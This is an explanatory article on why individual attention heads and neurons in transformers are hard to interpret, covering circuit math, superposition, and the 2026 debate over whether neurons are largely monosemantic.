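# Why single attention heads and neurons are hard to interpret in deep transformers

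## What attention heads, neurons and features are

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs, at each token, a score for every token that could come next. Its layers alternate between two types. Attention layers move information between tokens, and each consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each token separately and consist of neurons. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that uses a network's weights and internal activity to recover the procedure the network carries out. Researchers in this field have mostly started from the parts built into the network, studying one head or neuron at a time to find out what it does.

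Interpreting individual parts works surprisingly well in a model with a single attention layer, but often doesn't in deep models. The reasons are mathematical, so this section first describes the parts precisely.

### The residual stream

The model keeps one vector for each token, which starts as the token's embedding (its column in a learned matrix W_E). Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix W_U converts the vector into logits, one score per vocabulary item, and these become probabilities for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers pass information through it. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens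 of thousands in large ones.

A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix, and "writes" to it by adding the product of another matrix. So the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier heads and MLP layers. Much of the reason for studying parts individually is that one can examine what each term contributed to this sum. Anything a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer adds its negative.

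The individual coordinates of the stream, however, have no special meaning. Rotating every stream vector and adjusting all the matrices to match would change the coordinates but not the model's outputs, so the stream is said to have no privileged basis. An MLP layer multiplies the stream vector by an input matrix to get one number per neuron, and passes each number through an activation function. It then scales a fixed direction for each neuron by that neuron's resulting number and adds the scaled directions to the stream. The simplest activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Because it acts on each neuron separately, rotating the neuron values before applying it would change the result, so neurons do have a privileged basis. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

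### One head, written out

Textbook accounts of an attention layer stack the results of all its heads, r¹, r², and so on, into one long vector and multiply that by a big output matrix. Cut the matrix into blocks, one per head, and the same product becomes a sum:

W_O¹ r¹ + W_O² r² + W_O³ r³ + …

The stacked version runs faster on hardware, but the sum makes it clear that each head in a layer adds its own contribution to the stream independently, without receiving the other heads' outputs.

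A head does its work in three steps. It multiplies the stream vector x_j of every token j by a matrix W_V, which gives a short value vector v_j. For each token i it then takes a weighted average of the values, r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where the weight A_ij tells how much token i attends to token j. Finally it multiplies the average by the output matrix W_O and adds the result to the stream at token i. Elhage and colleagues collapse the three steps into one line:

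h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

Here x stands for the stream vectors of all tokens together, and h(x) for everything the head adds to them. The table A is the attention pattern. In the tensor product ⊗, the matrix on the left mixes vectors across tokens, and the matrix on the right acts on each token's vector separately. For a single token i, the formula is h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j.

The attention pattern comes from the stream too:

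A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x)

The matrix W_Q turns the vector of the token that is attending into a query, W_K turns the vector of each candidate token into a key, and the dot product of query and key is a score. Softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides by their total, so that the weights are positive and sum to one. A mask sets the weight of all later tokens to zero, since a language model may not look ahead. (Implementations also divide the scores by a constant, which one can fold into the weights.)

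In both formulas, the four matrices appear only in pairs. The product W_Qᵀ W_K, written W_QK and called the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product W_O W_V, written W_OV and called the OV circuit, determines what the head moves from there. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of practical interpretability methods, still divides heads into a "where" unit and a "what" unit. Both products are square matrices as wide as the stream, but their rank is low because a head's queries, keys and values often have only 64 or 128 dimensions. A head can therefore read and pass on only a small part of what the stream contains.

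In an invented example, a head reads the three tokens *the dogs often* and helps the model continue with *bark* rather than *barks*. The residual stream has four dimensions, which represent "noun", "plural", "adverb" and "the subject is plural". The fourth is zero until the head writes to it. The vectors are (0, 0, 0, 0) for *the*, (1, 1, 0, 0) for *dogs* and (0, 0, 1, 0) for *often*. The head's query is 2.08 times the adverb coordinate, its key is the noun coordinate, its value is the plural coordinate, and its output is added to the fourth coordinate.

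At *often* the query is 2.08 and the keys of the three tokens are 0, 1 and 0, so the scores are 0, 2.08 and 0. Exponentiation turns them into 1, 8 and 1, and division by the total gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The full attention pattern, with the attending token at the left, is:

| | the | dogs | often |
|---|---|---|---|
| **the** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **dogs** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **often** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

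The values are 0, 1 and 0, so the weighted average at *often* is 0.8, and the head adds the vector (0, 0, 0, 0.8) to the stream there. The stream at *often* is now (0, 0, 1, 0.8), which still marks an adverb but also indicates a plural subject. The unembedding can use this to raise the score of *bark*. Elhage and colleagues often saw roughly similar heads in models slightly larger than their toy models. Those heads copy some mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words.

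In the middle row of the table, the query at *dogs* is zero, so all scores are equal. The weights must still sum to one, so the head spreads its attention evenly and writes an unneeded 0.5. Trained heads sometimes avoid this by attending mostly to a default token whose value vector is small, which adds almost nothing to the output. An attention pattern can therefore show a large weight that has hardly any effect, so it helps to scale each weight by the length of the corresponding value vector before interpreting the pattern.

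### Two heads with names

At every token, a previous-token head puts most of its attention weight on the token just before and moves information about that token forward. If the earlier token had some property X, the head writes what Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) calls prev(X) into the residual stream at the next token. This is a different entry from X, because "the previous token was X" must not get mixed up with "this token is X".

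An induction head continues repeated sequences. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends from the new A to the old B and makes B a more likely next token. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of completely random tokens. On ordinary text, a head could make the same prediction using statistics about which words tend to follow which, but on random tokens only the repetition helps. The rule works for any A and B. When there is no earlier A, the induction heads in the small models that Elhage and colleagues analysed attend to the first token and do nothing.

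Olsson and colleagues found that heads' scores on this test form a continuum, with a clear group far above chance. In larger models, the matching also becomes looser. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5, a language model made by Anthropic, that does induction on rhyme. At the word "gleam", it attends to the line break that followed "dream" some lines earlier and predicts another line break. It copies exactly as an ordinary induction head does, but it matches words by vowel sound instead of looking for the same token. Models with a single attention layer have no induction heads, because an induction head depends on the output of a head in an earlier layer.

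### Reading a one-layer model from its weights

The case for treating the head as a unit of study rests largely on the simplest transformers that have heads, those with one attention layer and no MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues start with an even simpler model that has no layers. It embeds a token and immediately unembeds it, which can be written as T = W_U W_E. Because the model has no access to other tokens, the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, which describe which token tends to follow which.

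Now add one attention layer. The model becomes a product of three factors: embed, add the outputs of all heads, unembed. Multiplying the product out gives a sum with one term for every path from input to output:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

The first term is the direct path. Id is the identity matrix, which moves nothing between tokens, so this term can only supply bigrams, such as "Obama" often following "Barack". Every other term belongs to a single head h. The matrix in its brackets maps source tokens through that head's OV circuit to the logits. It has a row and a column for every vocabulary item, and each entry is the amount by which the head raises or lowers one output token's logit when it attends to one source token. The QK circuit expands into a table of the same size, W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, with a score for each pair of attending token and source token. Both tables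 can be computed from the weights, without running the model on any text.

The two circuits can be analyzed separately even though the softmax between them is nonlinear. Suppose we run the model once and record the attention patterns, which depend only on the QK circuit. If we run it again with those patterns frozen, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

Together the two tables describe what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, which are three-token patterns of the form *source … destination out*, where any amount of text may separate the first two tokens. The head attends from the destination to the source, and the source changes the probability of the output. One of their examples is "Israel … K" followed by "nes", the start of "Knesset". Many others are plain copying, where an earlier word becomes more likely in places where it would fit. Some heads also copy words that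 are tokenized differently the second time. For example, a tokenizer may store " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph", and some heads attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". By a summary measure based on eigenvalues (roughly, whether sets of tokens raise their own probability when a head attends to them), 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mostly copying. The measure is good evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

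The tables also explain mistakes that would look senseless if we saw only the model's outputs. A head stores a skip-trigram in two parts. The QK table pairs the source token with the destination, and the OV table pairs the source with the output, so the head can't store a rule that depends on all three tokens at once. Suppose one head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Then "in" and "at" both attend to "keep", and attending to "keep" raises both "mind" and "bay", so the head must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues found errors of this kind throughout their models' weights.

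With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to that of someone looking at the weights of a giant linear regression, who knows how the procedure works but can't hold all of it in mind. Even in this model, a head isn't wholly separate from its neighbours. It may have a weight of zero for some pair of tokens because another head already does that job. The derivation also leaves out biases and layer normalization (a rescaling step before each layer), but this matters little because they mostly fold into nearby weights. Leaving out the MLP layers matters much more, since they hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and their activation function prevents the weights from being multiplied together in this way.

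Still, the result gave researchers a part of the model with an exact mathematical description and a readable effect, and they have kept using it. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) bases its analysis of small models on the same vocabulary-by-vocabulary tables. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) studies the heads that appear when developers train models to reason. It acknowledges that many heads mix unrelated things, but it analyzes single heads anyway because the alternatives require more computation and transfer less easily between models.

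### Features and superposition

Heads and neurons are parts of a network, and interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for what the network represents. A feature is a property of the input, or of the output to come, such as "this is a plural noun" or "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to find and consider three candidates without choosing one, but they do hold that networks store features as directions. Each feature i has a direction W_i, and when several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

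A monosemantic neuron responds to a single feature, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. If every neuron were monosemantic, we could interpret a network by labelling its neurons. One explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that when one feature is present, features with overlapping directions also appear faintly present.

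Two dimensions can represent three features, but the features interfere with one another. For example, their directions can be unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. Each feature is read out by taking the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and applying a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two negative values are interference, and the ReLU sets them to zero, giving the correct answer of 1, 0, 0. If the first two features are both present at strength 1, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the ReLU gives 0.5, 0.5, 0, which identifies the right features but at half strength. If all three are present at strength 1, their vectors cancel and every reading is zero.

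How well this works depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is present on 5 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on fewer than one input in a hundred. The network can then store three features instead of two with little loss. Features that are seldom active are called sparse, and sparsity is what makes superposition useful. The triangle also shows where polysemantic neurons could come from. If the two dimensions were neurons, with the first aligned to the first feature's direction, the three features would shift that neuron's activation by 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and no single label would fit it.

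In experiments by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, the triangle arose from training. They trained small networks of the form x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b) to compress a list of artificial features x into a narrower layer and then restore it. With 20 features and 5 dimensions, a version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when features were usually present. As the features became sparser, it began to store more than five, first as pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions and later in other arrangements. In a larger run, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into regular shapes: opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. Each shape gives a feature a particular share of a dimension, such as one half in a pair and two thirds in a triangle.

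Elhage and colleagues think the neat geometry may be partly a quirk of the toy model, but they expect superposition itself to carry over to real networks. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT found some direct support for this in the output layers of four families of open models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, all tokens had a representation, their vectors overlapped, and the overlap shrank in inverse proportion to the model's width, as the geometry predicts. Tokens are easier to check than the features in the middle of a network, though, because no complete list of those features exists.

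### Where the one-layer picture breaks

A neuron always writes along one direction, while a head has an attention pattern, two circuits and an output of up to 64 or 128 dimensions. This added complexity can cause problems for interpretation that are hard to predict from the one-layer analysis.

One attention head can do several unrelated jobs. It can attend for different reasons on different tokens and write the results in different directions, which lets later layers separate them. A researcher who has studied only one of the jobs may mistake it for the head's whole function. Luger and colleagues describe a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that helps measure the length of a line, links the two halves of a year such as 1776, and links the pieces of long words.

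Several heads can also share one job, with none of them showing it clearly. Under the general hypothesis, called attention superposition, a layer implements more units of attention than it has heads, much as the triangle holds more features than dimensions. The evidence is unsettled. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into many small pieces. The pieces in its attention layers typically spanned several heads, including the pieces that make tokens attend to the previous token. A month later, Luger and colleagues wrote that they suspected such sharing happens but knew of no confirmed example in a real large language model.

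Heads in different layers can also combine. An earlier head can change where a later one attends, or it can write information that the later head reads and carries further. In the second case, the two together act as an additional head, called a "virtual attention head", which is not one of the model's individual components. The path expansion of a one-layer model has no terms that involve more than one head. A second layer adds a term for every pair of heads in different layers, and a third adds terms for chains of three. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers.

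## Whether single neurons can be interpreted

A neuron writes to the residual stream along only one direction, so it can't separate two functions in its output as a head can. If a neuron responds to both French text and chemical formulas, it adds a vector in the same direction in both cases, and only the vector's length can vary. Later layers have to tell the two cases apart using other information, such as which other neurons are active at the same time or what is already in the stream.

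Looking at other neurons can help identify which feature a neuron is responding to. Suppose an MLP layer has four neurons and each feature activates a different pair of them. There are six pairs, so the layer can represent six features, and each neuron responds to three of them. If we see one neuron active, three features are possible, but if we see both members of a pair, only one is. This fails when features occur together. For example, the feature for neurons 1 and 2 and the feature for neurons 3 and 4 together activate the whole layer, but so do the features for 1 and 3 and for 2 and 4. This rarely matters if features are sparse, so the layer as a whole is usually unambiguous, even though someone labelling it one neuron at a time would end up with four lists of three unrelated features.

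### Ambiguity that other neurons don't resolve

In January 2024, Brian Chen and Chris Olah of Anthropic described two neurons that each had unrelated meanings, which no other neuron helped to tell apart. Both were in one-layer models that the team had trained to keep very few neurons active at a time, in an effort to make neurons monosemantic.

One neuron responded mainly to "it's", to "and/", and to "many of" or "some of". The model still made sensible predictions for each, because the residual stream carries the current token to the output alongside the neuron's contribution. In an invented example, the neuron raises the logits of "or", "them" and "been" by 3 whenever it fires. After "and/", the slash itself raises "or" and "www" by 3, since both often follow a slash. "Or" now has a total of 6 and the other three words have 3 each, which gives "or" 87 per cent of the probability among the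 four. There would have been three equally likely candidates with the neuron alone, or two with the slash alone. A researcher who looked only at the MLP layer, even at all its neurons, couldn't tell which of the three inputs had occurred.

To prevent information from bypassing the MLP layer through the residual stream, Chen and Olah trained another model in which the layer's output replaced the residual stream instead of adding to it. They still found a polysemantic neuron. It fired weakly on personal pronouns, where the model predicted words like "was" and "said", and strongly on the "m" of "diplomacy", where the model predicted "acy".

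The strength of a neuron's activation normally shows how much of a feature is present, but it can instead show which feature is present. The softmax at the output makes this possible. Let the activation x be 1 for feature A, 2 for B and 3 for C, and let the output scores for A, B and C be x, 3x − 3 and 5x − 8. At x = 1 the scores are 1, 0 and −3, so A scores highest. At x = 2 they are 2, 3 and 2, so B does. At x = 3 they are 3, 6 and 7, so C does. If the model multiplies all the scores by 100 before the softmax, the correct feature gets nearly all the probability. This works only for features that never occur together.

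Both neurons come from models with an unusual training objective, and the change to the residual stream severely hurt the second model's performance. These examples show that training can produce such codes, but not how often ordinary language models use them.

### The older case for superposition

Doubts about interpreting single neurons go back to work on image-recognition networks. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, cites a 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that individual neurons were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Later researchers found image neurons that fired on unrelated concepts. One, in a network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, Geva and colleagues counted an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron.

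In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested how many neurons it takes to detect a feature. They trained linear classifiers to recognize properties of the input text using only k neurons, and varied k. A classifier needs only one neuron if the feature has its own, but more if several neurons share the feature. They found both cases, so even the older evidence did not show that all neurons were polysemantic.

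Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either. Two neurons have room for two features without superposition. If the first feature changes the neurons' activations by 0.7 and 0.7, and the second by 0.7 and −0.7, the two directions are at right angles and don't interfere, yet both neurons respond to both features. Neurons may therefore be polysemantic only because the network's features don't line up with individual neurons.

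Either way, researchers had a reason to study directions instead of neurons, and in 2023 many turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activation vector h as a sum,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where the d's are directions from a learned dictionary, usually much larger than the number of neurons, and only a few of the strengths f are above zero on any one token. Anthropic applied the method to the MLP layer of a one-layer model and obtained features that were easier to interpret than the neurons. By January 2024 Anthropic had also found readable features in an eight-layer model, and in some much larger ones it found features that fired on the same concept in many languages. The researchers were less sure what the features were. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, they couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had found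 the network's own features or just clusters of similar images.

Single neurons proved hard to interpret in that period. In Anthropic's one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that used a language model to explain neurons found about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by its most generous measure. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Nick Cammarata published in October 2026, cites both figures and argues that the field misread this evidence. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, started the OpenAI project and co-wrote the paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous.

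### The case for reading neurons directly

Cammarata's main number comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. It counts "poles" rather than neurons. The MLP neurons in most current models multiply two quantities, a gate and a second signal:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

The vectors g and u are learned, x is the residual stream vector, and SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU. The second factor can be negative, so the neuron can either add its output vector w to the stream or subtract it, and each sign is called a pole. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative therefore counts as two poles with one main job each. Counting this way is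 reasonable for judging whether later layers can tell the jobs apart, since the neuron writes in opposite directions, but the 90 per cent figure is not the share of neurons that have one main job.

The 1.7 and 90 per cent figures also come from different models and different standards, so they aren't a like-for-like comparison, as the blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, in the Hindustan Times, reports a better one. Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project, and used modern AI tools to examine a random sample of 500 neurons. He judged that about 70 per cent had one main meaning. The model hadn't changed, so the difference must come from better tools and a different standard for what counts as interpretable.

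Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to superposition. In this account, a neuron comes to detect new things during training that are related to those it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic. Cammarata explains the cat-and-car neuron similarly, as detecting a V shape found in both a cat's face and the front of a car seen at an angle.

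If networks pack unrelated things into the same neuron when they run out of neurons, smaller networks should have more mixed neurons. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and reports that the neurons of the small ones cover coarser concepts instead. For example, one neuron might respond to many types of car, where a larger network has a neuron for each. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original network were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent were after improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. This is good evidence that faults in the architecture caused much of the difficulty in interpreting that network's neurons, but it doesn't settle the matter for language models, which have far more to represent.

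In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose MLP layers consist of many separate blocks ("experts"), only a few of which run on each token. To find a neuron's functions, they traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later neurons used its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode with far more effect than the rest.

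Tigges and colleagues also tested how good short descriptions of neurons were. Given only the description, a judge model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is rarely about the neuron's subject. A harder test was to simulate the neuron's activations token by token. Replacing the real activations with the simulated ones, in the range where the neuron fires strongly, repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

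Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, came to a similar view in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by looking at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One of their examples, a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, is active both when the answer is the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, and an earlier automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention the name John. But in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John".

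Shone and Dunlap find that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The 2024 "it's" neuron presumably does this, since it promotes continuations for all its meanings whenever it fires. Such neurons therefore appear to be uncommon, although the figure is a share of cases, not of neurons. A neuron could also still fire on many unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron does.

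A neuron's label can be useful even if it is imperfect. In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons by what made them fire and what their outputs added, and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat keyword and similarity search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods.

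### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to Nanda. People can agree on what the V-shape neuron responds to and still disagree about whether to call it polysemantic. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars. Their shared shape explains why training put them together, but a later neuron that recognizes cats still needs other information to rule out a car, just as it would if the pairing were arbitrary.

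Cammarata concedes much of this. The percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and what one counts as a single thing, such as whether closely related idioms in two languages are merged. The essay's stronger claim is that neurons seldom mix things arbitrarily. In the samples Cammarata examined most closely, about 97 per cent of neurons showed no arbitrary mixing in their strong activations. Some apparent mixtures came from faults in the tools. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to respond to unrelated things because a tool that looked only at the preceding text missed that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

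The same observations can support opposite conclusions. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) break a neuron's activations into small semantic components and cluster them into modes, much as Tigges and colleagues cluster circuits. They present the result as hidden polysemanticity, and their multi-part explanations match the neurons' activations better than explanations written in a single pass. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. For someone trying to understand a model, the number of modes matters less than whether a short description covers them and predicts what the neuron will do.

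### One neuron with one job, one job with many neurons

Even if every neuron had a single job, each job could still involve many neurons. For example, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about a hundred neurons are enough to control subject–verb agreement. They also found that circuits made of neurons can be as small as circuits made of sparse-autoencoder features, which weakens one practical argument for using the autoencoder. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

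In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for such groups without deciding in advance what the groups should do. On each of ten million prompts, they estimated how much every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B affected the predicted next token by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the token's log-probability. They kept the top five neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than chance would predict, and split the resulting network into groups. They then tested the groups on new prompts. A group passed if removing it changed the prediction a lot and zeroing nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers changed it little.

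One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured the group's effect by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Without the six neurons, the median divergence from the normal prediction was 4.99. When the researchers instead kept only ten of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median divergence was 0.053. The ten were the original six and four that rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts.

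The six neurons can compensate for one another. On prompts where the group passed the tests, the strongest neuron alone produced most of the group's effect. Removing all six gave an average divergence of 4.56, and restoring only that neuron reduced it to 0.68. Yet removing the same neuron from the full group left the divergence almost unchanged, between 0.06 and 0.07, because the other five compensated. A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would see little effect from any of them. Some groups lack this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

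Groups of up to 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, against 3 per cent for a random baseline. Many of the successes involved common phrases, grammar and formatting. The search could have missed other groups, partly because it covered only the last token of each prompt and put each neuron in just one group at each setting, so the true share could be higher. So far, though, a small set of neurons has explained part of the prediction on only a minority of prompts.

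Information shared across neurons could also go unnoticed when it is carried by weak activations. Suppose a hundred neurons each activate at strength 1 for a different feature, and a further feature activates all hundred at strength 0.1. A later layer can read this further feature by multiplying each activation by 0.1 and adding the results, which gives 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If instead one neuron is active for its own feature, the sum is only 0.1. Someone who examined only strong activations would label all hundred neurons correctly but miss the further feature.

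Anthropic designed an activation function, SoLU, to discourage superposition. It reduced performance, which Anthropic recovered by adding a normalization step. According to a passage quoted in *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, SoLU's designers then suspected that this step let superposition back in through smaller activations. Cammarata finds that weak activations mostly occur on topics related to a neuron's main subject. The *Titanic* neuron, for example, fires weakly on other voyages and on steam engines. But examining one neuron's weak activations can't rule out a code that can only be read from a hundred neurons together.

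Removing the weak activations is a better test. When Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2 per cent on every forward pass, the model's loss (its average prediction error) rose by only 2.9 per cent. If weak activations carried much of the information the model uses, the loss should have risen far more. But an average can hide damage to something rare. If the loss rose twentyfold on one token in a thousand and stayed the same elsewhere, the average would rise by only about 2 per cent.

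The result may also depend on the model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. The Gemma 3 models are "dense", meaning they have no separate experts and run all their neurons on every token. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest of them to 21.5 per cent in the largest. Both are well above the 7.8 per cent that Tigges and colleagues kept in a mixture-of-experts model, where they had also left one always-active expert untouched. The number of neurons needed per token still rose about twentyfold between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, because the largest has so many more neurons.

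Even if each neuron has a clear label, a researcher still has to work out what the neurons do together. Nanda said in Hindustan Times that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does, but that it is hard to guarantee the picture is complete. For example, a neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role when it fires together with some other representation.

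## Attention heads that do several unrelated jobs

Unlike a neuron, an attention head can write the results of unrelated jobs along different directions, so later layers can read each result separately.

### How two jobs fit in one head

The invented head in the first section attended from *often* to *dogs* and added the information that the subject was plural to the stream. Its query, key and value each needed only one number. With a second number in each, the same head could also detect years. Suppose the tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776". The second query number is 2.08 at three-digit tokens, the second key and value numbers are 1 at the token "1", and all three are zero elsewhere. The output matrix adds the second number to a new stream coordinate that represents "this is a year".

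The score for a pair of tokens is now a sum of two products:

score = query₁ × key₁ + query₂ × key₂

At *often*, only the first product can be above zero, so the head attends to nouns. At "776", only the second can, so it attends to "1". In "dogs of 1776", the scores at "776" are 0 for *dogs*, 0 for *of*, 2.08 for "1" and 0 for "776" itself. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.09, 0.09, 0.73 and 0.09. The head writes 0.73 to the year coordinate. It also writes 0.09 to the plural coordinate, because it still attends slightly to *dogs*.

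The head writes the results of its two jobs along directions at right angles, so later layers can tell them apart without using any other head. This is why Luger and colleagues argue that a head, unlike a neuron, can be polysemantic without superposition. If this head wrote both results along the same direction, it would be polysemantic with superposition, because later layers would need the outputs of other heads to work out which job it had done.

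Jobs in the same head still share one softmax. If a token after "dogs of 1" triggered both jobs, *dogs* and "1" would each get a weight of 0.44, and both results would be weaker than if the head were doing only one job. Jobs can therefore share a head best when they seldom arise at the same token.

Because the jobs in a head share a softmax, one job can also switch off another. Suppose a model sees only the strings ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT, and must predict the last letter. At Q, one head attends to B if the string contains it, and writes nothing. Otherwise the head attends to C and raises the logit of T, or attends to D and raises the logit of F, which is correct for both strings that start with A. A second head handles the strings that start with B. It attends to A if the string contains it, and writes nothing. Otherwise it raises F for C and T for D. A sum of independent skip-trigrams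 couldn't solve this task, because no single earlier letter makes T more likely than F.

The example corrects the first section's account of one-layer models, in which a researcher could read each skip-trigram from the weights. Here, the score between Q and C means little without the score between Q and B. Chris Olah, who co-wrote that account, replied that he knew skip-trigrams compete for attention but hadn't realized that competition could produce this behaviour. We don't know how often trained heads use such priority rules. Luger and colleagues couldn't detect them because they examined one pair of tokens at a time.

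One can look for separate jobs in a head's weights by splitting a weight matrix into simple parts. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum,

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

where each term reads along one direction v, writes along one direction u and has a strength σ. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied this to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. They looked closely at head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6, counting from zero), which helps complete sentences like "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to" with "Jerry". Other researchers had called it a "name mover" because it copies the name.

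One of the head's directions separated words for people from words for actions, with values of 2.87 for "Jerry" and 2.78 for "Mary" but −4.33 for "went" and −4.17 for "gave". Another responded to names, usually more strongly at their first mention, and a third picked out the first token of the text. When Ahmad and colleagues kept only about 9 per cent of the directions throughout the model, its accuracy on this task fell from 79 to 70 per cent.

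This shows that a small part of each head's weights accounts for most of its contribution to the task, but it's weaker evidence that head 9.6 has unrelated jobs. The decomposition produces directions at right angles whatever the head does, and separating people from actions could be a step in finding the right name. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal reason to expect singular directions to match the head's real subroutines.

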